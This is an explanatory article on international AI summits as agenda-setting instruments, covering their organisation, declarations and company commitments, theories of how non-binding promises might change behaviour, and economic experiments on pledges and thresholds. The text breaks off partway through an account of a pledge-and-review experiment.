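# Summits and multi-stakeholder forums as agenda-setting instruments in technology governance

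## What technology summits are and what they produce

A technology summit is a meeting of heads of state, ministers or company leaders that a host calls to produce a public result by a fixed date. The best-known current series deals with artificial intelligence (AI). It began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. Switzerland will hold the next summit in Geneva in June 2027. Governments and scientists have held comparable meetings on climate change, nuclear material, genetic engineering and the internet.

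These meetings usually end in promises that no court can enforce. The organisers hope that leaders will feel obliged to keep them because they made them in public and expect to meet again. It remains a question whether leaders do keep them, and whether those who do would have acted the same way without the summit.

### Summits, forums and joint statements

A multi-stakeholder forum is a meeting or standing body in which companies, researchers and civil society groups, such as charities and campaign groups, take part alongside governments. One example is the Internet Governance Forum, which meets under the United Nations to discuss how the internet should work. It has held twenty annual meetings so far, nineteen hosted by governments and one held online because of COVID-19. An advisory group appointed by the UN Secretary-General draws up the programme. Unlike a summit, which must have something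 to show by a set date, a forum like this can continue for decades as a place to talk.

Company leaders and researchers attend the AI summits, but only government representatives sign the final declarations, according to *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025). One exception is IFAD, a UN agency that finances farming in poor countries, which is among the endorsers listed in the Embassy of India, Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026). A company that attends a summit therefore makes no commitment unless it signs a separate text.

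A joint statement is a text, agreed by the participants, that records shared views or intentions and is not legally binding. The wording usually makes its non-binding status clear. In the New Delhi declaration, the word "voluntary" occurs ten times, and the endorsing countries mostly "take note" of the summit's new initiatives. Not every participant necessarily signs. The Paris statement, as published by the Prime Minister of Canada, opens in the name of participants from "over 100 countries", including companies and civil society. But *France's AI Action Summit*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, puts the number of signatories at 61 countries and regional blocs. The United States and the United Kingdom were not among them.

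By contrast, a treaty is binding under international law on the states that ratify it. A regulator is a public body with legal powers, such as the power to demand documents or impose fines. *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation* (2026) makes the same distinction within countries, between statutes, which can create duties, and voluntary guidance, which organisations can ignore without penalty, however detailed it is.

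Standards bodies differ less obviously from summits, since companies can usually choose whether to follow a standard. But standards are technical, specifying, for example, how to run a test and what counts as passing it. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, includes the argument that "principles and declarations alone are not enough" and that technical standards have to turn them into working safeguards. ITU writes standards itself, so it has an interest in this view, but the point seems sound. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), for instance, calls for AI that is "human-centric, trustworthy and responsible", which is too general for an engineer to test a product against.

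### How a summit is made

A summit starts with a government that wants to host it. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) recounts that as early as 2018 a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British parliament, suggested a global AI summit in London. The committee feared that Britain would otherwise become a "passive observer" of the technology. The Swiss government gave similar reasons in 2025 for wanting the Geneva meeting, saying that it could help shape the debate and advertise the country as a research and innovation hub. La Télé's *Sommet sur l'IA 2027 à Genève* (2026) put the expected cost at nearly six million francs, which is cheap publicity for a state, and reported that sponsors are to have no influence in return for their money.

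The host picks the topic and the guests. Britain called the Bletchley meeting to identify next steps for the safe development of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose systems of the time, according to the UK government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). Fifteen months later, France spread its programme over five topics, one of which was trust in AI. Guest lists can vary even within a single summit. China joined the declaration on Bletchley's first day, but it is not on the list for the smaller leaders' session on the second day. That list, in the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), names ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Martinet and colleagues, 2025) warns that this arrangement depends heavily on each host's ability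 to organise a complex event quickly.

Officials negotiate the text beforehand, and the European Union left an unusually clear record of this for the Paris summit. On 2 December 2024, its member states authorised the European Commission, the EU's executive, to negotiate. National delegations discussed drafts on 14, 21 and 31 January, and the Commission submitted the final version on 4 February (Council of the European Union, *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence*, 2025). All the member states had voted in favour by the evening of 6 February (Council of the European Union, *End of Written Procedure*, 2025), before the summit opened on 10 February. Italy attached a note reserving its position on one of the summit's main initiatives, a platform for public-interest AI, because "there are not enough details about it available to date".

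The Council of the European Union's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) still began "Participants from XX countries" in the copy that delegations received on 7 February. It also used the past tense for discussions of AI and energy that had not yet taken place ("We have discussed, at a Summit for the first time").

The New Delhi summit followed the same pattern. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a draft that circulated eight days before the summit opened. It leaves the number of countries blank and lists the endorsers as "A", "B" and "C". Apart from those placeholders, the adopted text differs from the draft only in a few spelling and grammar corrections.

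So the bargaining is largely over when the leaders arrive. Even the most prominent refusal in Paris was foreseen. Transformer's *Leaked*, a news report from the week before, described American officials as unlikely to sign. If a summit changes what governments will sign, most of the change probably happens in the preceding weeks, under pressure of the deadline, and the leaders' conversation may add little to the text.

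The leaders' session gives participants an occasion to report on earlier promises. At the Seoul summit it took place online, according to the UK government's *UK and Republic of Korea to build on legacy of Bletchley Park*, while ministers met in person the next day. The South Korean president and the British prime minister co-chaired the leaders' session. According to the programme in the UK government's *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), "a limited number of participants" were asked to report on how they were fulfilling their Bletchley promises. This is a mild form of review, since the participants described their own performance.

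Governments and companies also save announcements for summits. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), a proposal for new international institutions, calls the summits a "hook" for states' own announcements. Some of these have little to do with risk. France used its summit to announce more than €109 billion of investment in its AI sector, according to CSIS, and *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reported a $200 billion boost for India.

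The last step is the handover to the next host. The Swiss president, Guy Parmelin, announced the 2027 Geneva summit to the leaders gathered in New Delhi, and Swissinfo's *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that the United Arab Emirates will follow in 2028. Most of this was planned in advance. At the Paris summit a year earlier, a Swiss minister had expressed interest in hosting, and three weeks before New Delhi the Swiss government's *AI Summit 2027* (2026) reported that the government had secured the funding and completed its preparations in close collaboration with India. According to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026), the Swiss have since appointed Fabiola Gianotti, a former head of the physics laboratory CERN, to steer the event and have planned a series of consultations beforehand.

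### What comes out of a summit

The declaration is the summit product that attracts the most press coverage. At Bletchley, 28 countries and the European Union agreed that frontier AI could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm" and resolved to cooperate on understanding the risk. Signatories can join after a summit ends. New Zealand joined the Bletchley declaration almost a year late, and IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026) reported three additions in the days after the Indian summit.

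Companies make their own promises in separate documents. In Seoul, sixteen developers, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Samsung, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. According to ITU, they promised, among other things, to publish before the Paris summit their plans for handling severe risks. Such promises need not have a deadline. One commitment at New Delhi was to improve the testing of AI in under-represented languages, and Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI 'for growth and good' endorsed at global summit* notes that it left room for "flexibility" in tools and methods.

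A summit can also commission a scientific report, as Bletchley did with the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), in which more than 90 experts set out what researchers knew about advanced AI and where they disagreed. Its publication followed the summit schedule, with an interim version ready for Seoul and the full one for Paris.

Summits less often create new institutions. The clearest case is the international network of AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. Ten countries and the European Union agreed on it in Seoul, and a UK government press release said members would share information about models and about "AI harms and safety incidents". In the more cautious founding text, the leaders express a "shared ambition to develop" a network. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) nonetheless describes the network as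 arguably the main concrete effort at international coordination in this field.

A summit's most modest product is the date of the next meeting. The Bletchley Declaration ends, "We look forward to meeting again in 2024". Without a commitment like this, a summit is a single event after which nobody is due to report back.

The main AI summits so far, and the one in preparation, are these:

| Summit | Date | Theme | Main text |
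|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park | 1–2 November 2023 | Safety of frontier AI | Bletchley Declaration: 28 countries and the EU at the time |
| Seoul | 21–22 May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | Seoul Declaration: 10 countries and the EU |
| Paris | 10–11 February 2025 | Public-interest AI, work, innovation and culture, trust, global governance | Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable AI for People and the Planet: 61 countries and regional blocs |
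| New Delhi | 18–19 February 2026, within a five-day event | Spreading the benefits of AI | AI Impact Summit Declaration: 91 countries and organisations by 24 February 2026 |
| Geneva | 21–22 June 2027 (planned) | "Bridging Innovation and Trust" | None yet |

### From a signed text to a lower risk

Organisers want summits to produce visibility, political will and milestones. Visibility means that leaders, journalists and the public notice a problem they had been ignoring. Political will is leaders' readiness to make sacrifices for a goal, and it shows in the budgets, laws, staffing or restrictions they accept. A speech is poor evidence of political will because it requires no sacrifice. Milestones are stated results with dates, against which anyone can check progress.

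Summit texts vary in how well they set milestones. The Seoul companies' promise to publish their plans before the Paris summit is a good milestone because it is easy to check whether the plans exist by then. Ministers at Seoul were vaguer. In their statement, reprinted in the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024), they plan to work out at what level the risks from frontier AI would become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals" before Paris. This sets a date, but it would be hard to show that they had failed to meet an ambition. The Paris priorities, such as "Making AI sustainable for people and the planet", have no date and no way to check whether they have been met.

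A summit's results can be divided into outputs, outcomes and impacts. An output is something produced, such as a report, an institute or a published plan. An outcome is a change in behaviour, and an impact is a fall in the risk itself. If a company publishes a safety plan because it promised to at Seoul, the plan is an output. If the company then delays a model because a test in the plan went badly, the delay is an outcome, and if the delay prevents an accident, that is an impact. Each kind of result may fail to lead to the next. A company can publish a plan and ignore it, or follow it faithfully and find that it covered the wrong danger.

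Most of the achievements people credit to summits are outputs rather than outcomes. Velasco and colleagues list the first declaration, the company commitments, the scientific report and the national safety institutes. They also claim, for instance, that the summits gave safety teams inside AI companies more influence, which would be a valuable outcome. But they were writing a policy memo, with help from a workshop that included organisers of earlier summits, so the claim is best read as informed testimony.

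Follow-through is action that carries out a promise after the meeting, whatever the reason for it, so crediting the summit also requires knowing what would have happened without it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for example, had each published a safety framework before the Seoul summit opened. All three kept their Seoul commitments by having frameworks in place by the Paris deadline, but they were also continuing what they had already been doing. The same document from a firm that had no framework before Seoul would be much better evidence of the summit's influence.

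This is partly because people prefer to promise what they already intend to do. The "hook" can also mislead observers about what a summit produced. If a minister holds back a finished policy for three months to announce it at a summit, the policy will look like a result of the summit, even though the summit changed only the date of the announcement.

A summit and the action that follows it can also share a cause. Velasco and colleagues count the British AI Safety Institute among the early achievements of the summit series. Ritchie and colleagues instead describe both the institute and the summit as the British government's responses to alarm over the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. On that account, the institute might well have existed without the Bletchley summit. Both accounts could be partly right, because the coming summit may have sped up the institute's creation or helped it get a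 larger budget, but the order of events doesn't show how much the summit contributed.

A summit's direct outputs are the easiest to attribute to it. The Bletchley meeting clearly produced the Bletchley Declaration. The results that matter more are harder to attribute because new laws, competition, accidents or a change of government may also have contributed to them. A broken promise does not prove that a summit had no effect, since a company that publishes its safety plan two months late might have published nothing without the deadline.

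## Theory: how a meeting could change what governments and companies do

Because a summit cannot pass laws or impose fines, any effect it has comes through the people who attend or watch. It may change what they notice, what they can persuade their colleagues at home to accept, and what they expect their rivals to do. Political scientists and economists have theories about all three, most of them older than the AI summits.

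### Visibility

The best-known account of how problems get political attention comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon. His 1984 book on US federal policymaking, which Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) review in *Multiple streams analysis*, describes three "streams" that run separately. In the first, attention jumps from problem to problem. In the second, specialists slowly work out solutions. In the third, elections and shifts in the public mood change what politicians are willing to do. A major policy change needs all three to meet during a brief "window of opportunity", and most windows close before anyone uses them.

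A workable policy often has to exist before a problem gets attention, because attention can fade in weeks and the policy takes years to develop. Specialists circulate papers, hold hearings and trim their proposals until they look affordable and acceptable. Then they wait for a problem they can attach the proposals to. Kingdon calls the people who make this connection policy entrepreneurs.

Some policy windows open without warning, after an accident for example, but others open on schedule, and a summit could be one of these. Howlett (1998), in *Predictable and Unpredictable Policy Windows*, included conferences of Canada's first ministers among the events that might put an issue on the federal agenda. Policy entrepreneurs can prepare for a known date. The promises companies made at Seoul fit this pattern, because three leading developers had already published safety frameworks that the other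 thirteen signatories could use as a model.

Kingdon's theory is perhaps too easy to apply. Cairney and Zahariadis cite a count of 311 studies that used it in earnest between 2000 and 2014, but they worry that its main ideas are metaphors that researchers struggle to measure. Once a policy passes, an analyst can always say that a window was open. *Foreign policy entrepreneurs, policy windows, and 'pragmatic engagement'*, on American policy towards Myanmar in 2009, argues that windows vary in size and may be harder to use than successful cases suggest.

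Public attention also fades. Anthony Downs's *Up and down with ecology* (1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. At first only experts worry about a problem. Then a dramatic event alarms the public, which believes that a quick solution is possible. People gradually realise that a solution would be expensive and that some of them benefit from the present arrangements. They become discouraged or bored, and another issue draws their attention. In the last stage the problem gets little attention, but more than it did at the start, because the organisations and programmes founded at the peak usually survive.

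That last stage matters most for summits, since a two-day meeting can hardly keep the public interested for years but could leave an institute behind. Peters and Hogwood (1985), in *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle*, tested the idea on 2,071 cases between 1933 and 1982 in which the US government created, replaced or abolished a federal body. Most policy areas had a clear peak decade. In five areas where they compared activity before and after the peak, it averaged 66 percent higher afterwards. This supports Downs's claim that government interest survives, but it is weaker evidence about results, because replacing one office with another counts as activity even if the new office does the same work.

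Governments can also learn at a summit what other governments accept. A fact is common knowledge in a group if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Chwe (2001), in *Rational Ritual*, uses this idea to explain public ceremonies. Suppose that a British official privately briefs 28 governments on the dangers of advanced AI. Each government may be persuaded without knowing whether the other 27 were. If all 28 sign a declaration in front of cameras, each knows what the others have accepted and knows that they know it too. A government that would act only if others did too now has a reason to act.

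A summit's publicity is useful even when the text contains nothing new, because it creates common knowledge. Chwe (1998) argues in *Culture, Circles, and Commercials* that observers should judge such events by the common knowledge they generate as well as by their content. Refusals also become common knowledge. When the United States and the United Kingdom declined to sign the summit text in Paris, every other government learned that it could not count on them, and that the other governments had learned this too.

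### Political will

Leaders who notice a problem may still be unable to act on it because their own ministers, parties or industries object. Putnam's *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988) described international bargaining as a "two-level game". A leader negotiates with other leaders and with domestic groups at the same time, and needs a deal that both will accept.

Putnam's main example is the 1978 economic summit in Bonn. Germany promised extra government spending or tax cuts worth 1 percent of its national income, Japan promised new efforts to reach 7 percent growth, and President Carter promised to lift price controls on American oil by the end of 1980. In each government, a powerful minority already wanted the policy foreigners were demanding. The German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, posed as reluctant but "let himself be pushed" into a stimulus he privately favoured. American negotiators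 sometimes asked their counterparts to press the United States harder on oil. The three governments carried out virtually all of their promises.

Putnam concludes that the governments would very probably not have adopted these policies on the same scale and schedule without the summit, and that foreign pressure would have failed without domestic allies. The evidence for the first claim is unusually good for this kind of question, because Putnam could identify officials who had been losing the argument before Bonn and show how they used the summit afterwards. An official in the Japanese finance ministry, which had opposed the stimulus, attributed the result to "seventy percent foreign pressure".

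A safety team losing an argument inside a company, or a science ministry losing one to a finance ministry, could use a summit promise on AI in the same way. But at Bonn the leaders exchanged concessions, so each could show critics at home what the country had received. The AI declarations contain few such exchanges. A minister who promises safety tests gets no specific concession from another country in return, which makes the promise harder to defend at home.

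Summit deadlines affect officials more than voters. Ministries can leave a disagreement unresolved for years if nothing forces a choice, but once a leader is due at a summit, someone has to approve or reject the text. The European Union took just over nine weeks to go from a negotiating mandate to a vote on the Paris statement. However, vague wording is often the quickest way to finish on time, so a deadline can produce a text that leaves the disagreement unresolved.

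A public promise may also push a government or company to act, since one that breaks its word may face criticism at home and be trusted less in the next negotiation. This requires that the promise is clear enough to break, that somebody notices, and that the people who notice matter to whoever broke it. The UN's climate science panel argued in 2014 that violating a commitment has worse consequences, including damage to reputation, when the commitment is more legally binding (quoted in Harstad 2023, *International Climate Action*). If so, breaking a summit promise should have milder consequences than breaking a treaty. And if the damage is serious, careful leaders will protect themselves by promising less.

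### Milestones

In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling asked people where and when they would try to meet a stranger in New York if the two could not communicate. Most picked the information booth at Grand Central Station, and nearly all picked noon. These answers work because each person expects the other to think of them, even though many other places and times would be just as good in themselves. Such an answer is called a focal point.

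A summit can create a focal point by naming a number or a date. Climate negotiators, for example, have organised much of their work around a limit of 2 °C of warming. In AI, companies that are willing to publish safety plans might each wait for the others to go first, and "before the Paris summit" gave them a shared deadline. A focal point helps only those who already want to coordinate, so it would not by itself persuade an unwilling company to publish a plan.

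Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal's *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000) helps explain why states would put a milestone in a text that binds nobody. It describes agreements by how strongly they oblige the parties, how precise they are, and whether they give an outside body the power to interpret or enforce them. "Soft law" is weak on one or more of these. Abbott and Snidal argue that states choose it because it is quicker to negotiate, leaves them more control over their own affairs, and makes compromise easier between states that want different things. It also suits subjects that nobody yet understands well, since the parties can revise the terms as they learn.

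AI fits that last condition closely. In 2023 a treaty on testing frontier models would have had to define tests that hardly anyone knew how to run. The theory also implies that a soft commitment can be precise. The promise that companies made at Seoul, for example, had a precise deadline.

### One promise in two different games

Whether announcing a promise is enough depends on what each party gains by breaking it. Suppose two countries, A and B, make two promises at a summit. They will switch from their present format for reporting AI accidents to a better one, and they will hold back powerful new models for several months of safety tests. The table gives invented payoffs, with A's first. Higher numbers are better.

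| What the countries do | New reporting format | Delay for safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep the promise | 3, 3 | 3, 3 |
| A keeps it, B breaks it | 0, 0 | 1, 4 |
| A breaks it, B keeps it | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Both break it | 2, 2 | 2, 2 |

Choosing a reporting format is a coordination game. The two countries can't combine reports in different formats, so a country that breaks its word alone sees its payoff drop from 3 to 0. Neither country has a reason to lie, because if A secretly planned to keep the old format, it would want B to keep it too, and misleading B by announcing a switch would hurt A. A credible announcement is therefore enough for them to coordinate.

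The delay is a prisoner's dilemma. If B waits, A gets 3 by waiting and 4 by releasing its models early. If B does not wait, A gets 1 by waiting and 2 by releasing early. A gains a point by breaking its promise whatever B does, and B is in the same position. Both therefore release early and get 2, although each would get 3 if both waited. Here B learns nothing from A's announcement that it will wait, because a country that intended to cheat would announce the same thing.

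Repeated meetings can help countries cooperate. Suppose the countries play many rounds and each responds to the first breach by never cooperating again. A country that cheats gains one point in that round but loses one in every later round. Keeping the promise is therefore worthwhile if each country values the next round at least half as much as the present one. If a cheat can go unnoticed for two rounds, that threshold rises from 50 to about 71 percent. Reviews and inspections matter because they can expose cheating sooner, even when they carry no penalty of their own.

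Shared definitions, technical formats and emergency phone lines look like coordination games, while cutting emissions, limiting weapons and delaying a profitable product look more like prisoner's dilemmas. People dispute the classification because the payoffs depend on what leaders believe. A leader who thinks an untested model could cause a disaster at home might value releasing it alone at 2.5 instead of 4. That leader then does best by waiting if the rival also waits, so the dilemma becomes a coordination game. A leader who expects the first country with very advanced AI to gain a lasting military advantage would value releasing alone at far more than 4.

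A scientific report commissioned at a summit could change behaviour without any promise if it changed what leaders thought they would gain by racing. Conversely, a promise that looks like a coordination problem may turn out to be a prisoner's dilemma in its hardest part. For example, a country may adopt a common format for reporting accidents and then leave out its most embarrassing ones.

### Pledge and review

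The Paris Agreement on climate change uses a system called pledge and review, in which each party sets its own promise and the others then examine it. Harstad (2018), in *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining*, models it as a game:

1. Every country proposes its own contribution, at the same time as the others.
2. Everyone sees the full list, and each country learns how costly a delay would be for the others and for itself.
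3. Each country accepts or rejects the whole list.
4. If all accept, the pledges take effect. If anyone rejects it, they all wait and start again.

If countries knew exactly how impatient the others were, each would pledge only what suited it anyway, because it could always pledge slightly less without provoking a rejection. When they are unsure of this, a country that pledges too little runs the risk that an unusually patient one will reject the list of pledges, so it gives some weight to what the others want.

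That weight, *w*, is small. A value of 1 would mean that a country cared as much about the others' gains as about its own. If the countries are alike, and the shocks to their patience are independent and follow a symmetric, single-peaked distribution, *w* is at most one half. In Harstad's simplest example each country's pledge, measured as the effort beyond what it would have made anyway, is

*x* = *w*(*n* − 1)*α*/*β*

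where *n* is the number of countries, *α* is the benefit to a country from each unit that another contributes, and *β* sets how fast its own costs rise. Take five countries and set *α* and *β* to 1. With *w* at one quarter, each pledges 1 unit. It receives 4 units' worth of benefit from the others and pays a cost of one half, for a net gain of 3.5. If each had pledged 4 units, the net gain would have been 8. In this sense the set of pledges is inefficient: all five would be better off if all five promised more, but none has enough reason to do so alone.

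The conclusion can reverse when countries choose whether to join, because more of them will join a group that demands little. In Harstad's model the number of members is about 1 + 2/*w*. If *w* is 1, three countries join and contribute 2 units each, for a total of 6. If *w* is one quarter, nine join and still contribute 2 each, for a total of 18. Small pledges are also easier to keep, because countries gain less by breaking them.

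This defence of modest promises applies less well to AI. Harstad finds that pledge and review is the better procedure when many parties could join but few would do so regardless of the rules. Only a few countries and companies build frontier models, so there are few others to attract. The AI summits also lack the third step. The Paris statement went ahead without the United States and the United Kingdom, and at Seoul the companies promised to write their own plans, which the other signatories did not have to approve. In the model, fear of rejection raises pledges above what parties would have done anyway, so without it the pledges should fall back to that level.

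### The shallow-promise objection

Simmons (1998) writes in *Compliance with International Agreements* that the dominance of "realist" theories of power politics after the Second World War pushed research on compliance to the margins. When scholars returned to the subject, many reported that states mostly kept their agreements and seemed to do so without much threat of punishment.

George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, offer a less optimistic explanation. They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the school orchestras. She attends fifteen concerts in her own district and fifteen in a district without cuts, and hears few wrong notes in either. She concludes that rehearsals are useless, but the under-rehearsed orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. Similarly,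 states choose which promises to make, and they seldom spend years negotiating one they expect to break.

The important measure is therefore the "depth of cooperation", meaning how far an agreement requires states to depart from what they would have done without it. Deeper cooperation is harder to sustain. Downs and colleagues give the example of two countries that would each charge tariffs of 100 percent without an agreement. The countries can sustain a 5 percent cut if each violation leads to two periods of retaliation. Even the threat of permanent retaliation supports a cut of only about 37 percent. States that can't or won't punish each other are limited to shallower agreements.

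In most of their cases, the agreement either required little beyond what countries were already doing or planning, or came with stronger enforcement. The SALT II arms agreement allowed nuclear weapons to increase by 50 to 70 percent, much as the two sides had planned. Most of the cuts in ozone-damaging chemicals came before countries ratified the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that required them. As trade rules became more demanding, enforcement became stronger. From 1954 to 1978, oil tankers discharged between three and thirty times the legal limit. After 1978, governments required special ballast tanks and could detain ships without the right certificate. Detention cost the operator about $20,000 a day, and compliance became almost perfect.

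The scholars Downs and colleagues criticize, whom they call the "managerial school", do not think that most violations are attempts to cheat. Abram and Antonia Chayes, two leading members, blame ambiguous texts, governments' lack of means to comply, and social or economic changes outside governments' control. They recommend better dispute settlement, financial and technical help, and openness about who is doing what. On this view, officials learn how to carry out a policy through repeated soft agreements, which also reassure each side that the others are doing their part. That reassurance is valuable in the first column of the table above, and to the leader who fears an accident more than losing the race.

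Neither side is entirely right. Downs and colleagues accept that new ideas, technologies and prices have done more for cooperation than enforcement and dispute settlement combined. They also admit that some deep arms cuts of the early 1990s had no enforcement provisions, though the collapse of the Soviet bloc makes those cases hard to interpret. A promise can also become deeper after it is made. If a company promises to run safety tests it already runs, its behavior doesn't change at first, but if a competitor later starts releasing untested models, the promise may be the only thing that keeps the company from doing the same.

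Still, the objection weakens any claim that a high compliance rate proves summits work. The teaching argument implies that promises should become more demanding over time, but the record is mixed. Trade and European integration deepened, with stronger enforcement each time. Harstad points out that climate negotiators instead moved from the narrow but deep Kyoto Protocol to the broad but shallow Paris Agreement.

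### What each theory predicts

- If Kingdon is right about policy windows, the policies that governments adopt soon after a summit will mostly be ones that specialists had drafted beforehand.
- On Anthony Downs's account, press coverage will fall away after each summit, while the institutes founded at the peak will survive.
- Chwe's argument implies that a promise made in public will change more behaviour than the same promise made privately, where the parties want to act together.
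- Two-level games should produce the most follow-through in governments and companies where a faction already wanted the policy, and that faction should cite the summit in internal arguments.
- Focal points should make later targets cluster around the number or date that a summit named.
- If Abbott and Snidal are right, states will accept terms in a soft text that they would refuse in a treaty, and will revise them as they learn more.
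- Harstad's model predicts many participants and modest pledges that are mostly kept. Where nobody can reject the package, the pledges should match existing plans.
- The shallow-promise objection predicts high compliance with cheap promises, and much lower compliance with costly ones unless there are penalties.
- The managerial school expects failures mainly where promises are vague or the parties lack money and skills, and expects better dispute settlement, practical help and openness to reduce them.

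## Experiments on pledges, reviews and public criticism

Economists can test the effect of promises on a small scale, which is impossible with a real summit because it can't be rerun without them. They pay students to play a game in which some groups may make promises and others may not. If players are assigned to groups at random, a difference between the groups probably comes from the promises. Most of these games imitate climate negotiations, although researchers often leave the word "climate" out of the instructions to avoid swaying the players.

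### A game about a shared loss

In one common version, six players receive €40 each. In each of ten rounds, every player pays €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund holds at least €120 at the end, the players keep what they have left. If it falls short, they risk losing all of it. The group succeeds if everyone pays €2 a round, but each player would be better off if somebody else paid.

Manfred Milinski and colleagues introduced this game in 2008. Half of their groups reached the target when failure carried a 90 percent chance of losing the money. One in ten did when the chance was 50 percent, and none did when it was 10 percent. The last result makes sense because, at a 10 percent risk, a player who pays nothing keeps €36 on average, compared with €20 for a player who pays €2 a round.

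Tavoni, Dannenberg and Löschel (2010), in *Coordinating to Protect the Global Climate*, set the risk at 50 percent and added unequal wealth and public pledges. They fixed everyone's payments for the first three rounds. In the equal groups, all six players paid €2 a round. In the unequal groups, three players paid €4 a round and began the fourth round with €28, while the other three paid nothing and began it with €40. The richer players were meant to resemble countries that had grown wealthy on past emissions. In some groups, players could also make non-binding pledges about how much they would pay.

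Without pledges, 50 percent of the equal groups and 20 percent of the unequal groups reached the target. With pledges, 70 and 60 percent did. In every successful group the richer players made up the difference, while the failing groups often disagreed about how much of it richer players should cover. In *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation*, another experiment of this type, poorer players instead paid significantly more than richer ones, sometimes twice as much.

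Pledges seem to have helped here because the players already wanted the same result and needed to settle how much each would pay. This is close to the coordination game described earlier, in which an announcement is enough.

### When nobody knows where the danger lies

Tavoni's players knew that €120 would make them safe, but real negotiators rarely know the threshold so exactly. Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested how much this uncertainty matters with 400 students in groups of ten. Each student could contribute up to ten chips costing €0.10 each and up to ten costing €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each of the ten players. In the simplest version, each player lost €15 unless the group contributed 150 chips. In another, a computerised spinning wheel picked the threshold from between 100 and 200 chips after everyone had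 contributed.

With a known threshold, 18 of 20 groups avoided the loss, and 98 percent of players gave at least as much as they had pledged. With an unknown threshold, 16 of 20 groups gave so little that the loss was certain. The other four still faced at least an 80 percent risk of the loss, and all four incurred it. Players in the unknown-threshold groups pledged slightly more than those who knew the threshold but gave about half as much, and most broke their pledges. Uncertainty about the size of the loss, tested separately, made no significant difference.

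This happens because uncertainty about the threshold turns a coordination game into a prisoner's dilemma. If the threshold is known to be 150 and the group has given 149 chips, another expensive chip costs its buyer €1 and saves that buyer €15. If the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 and the group has given 120 chips, another expensive chip lowers each player's risk of losing €15 by one percentage point, which is worth 15 cents, and pays each player 5 cents. The ten players together gain €2, but the buyer gets back only 20 cents of the €1.

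The same calculation implies that a narrow enough range would restore cooperation. With these payoffs, contributing the last chip pays for itself only if the range is less than about 16 chips wide. Barrett and Dannenberg predicted such a dividing line and tested for it in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*. Four in ten groups avoided the loss when the range was 10 chips wide, and none did when it was 20, 30 or 100 chips wide.

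Scientists usually learn about a danger gradually, so Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, gave some players a warning halfway through the game. The 240 participants played in groups of six. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. Others knew only that it lay between $0 and $240, and some of these learned after five rounds that the range was narrower. The table shows what they paid and how many groups would have been safe with a threshold of $120.

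| What players knew about the threshold | Average group payment | Groups that paid at least $120 |
|---|---|---|
| $120 from the start | $119 | 90% |
| $0–240 throughout | $101 | 30% |
| $0–240, then $84–156 | $109 | 40% |
| $0–240, then $108–132 | $124 | 70% |

The narrow warning clearly raised payments in the second half of the game. Its effect on the share of safe groups could have been due to chance, because there were only ten groups of each type. Even after that warning, only a fifth of the groups paid the $132 that would have guaranteed their safety, though that was just $22 per player.

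These results are discouraging for summits that set milestones in fields where nobody knows where the danger begins. On average, the students facing an unknown threshold proposed a group target of about 166 chips, but their groups gave fewer than 80. Agreeing on a target did not change what each player gained by holding back. If the experiments are a guide, the severe-risk level that ministers discussed at Seoul would restrain governments much less if they chose it by compromise than if they believed the danger began there.

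An uncertain threshold may still be better than none. Hurlstone and colleagues cite earlier work in which players gave more with an uncertain threshold than with none. They also describe a game by Milinski and colleagues in which groups had to reach an intermediate target halfway through. This requirement modestly improved their chances of reaching the final target, which is some support for interim deadlines where the final goal is clear.

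### Adding a review

Barrett and Dannenberg (2016), in *An Experimental Investigation into ‘Pledge and Review’ in Climate Negotiations*, tested whether a review like the one in the Paris Agreement changes behaviour. They recruited 195 students at the University of Magdeburg in Germany and divided them into 39 groups of five. Each player had five chips worth €0.10 and fifteen worth €1, and every chip given to the group paid 5 cents to each member. If the group gave 50 chips or fewer, everyone was certain to lose €20. Above 50, the risk of that loss fell steadily, reaching zero if the group gave all 100 chips. Each player would leave with €24 if everyone gave all their chips and €14.50 if nobody gave any.

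Each game went through the same steps:

1. Every player proposed a target for the group, and the middle proposal became the target.
2. Every player pledged a number of chips.
3. The players gave chips in two rounds, and saw what the others had given after each.

In some groups the players also graded one another from 1 (very good) to 6 (insufficient), as German schools do, and everyone saw the average grades. The grading took place after the pledges, between the two rounds of giving, or at the end. The grades did not affect anyone's earnings.

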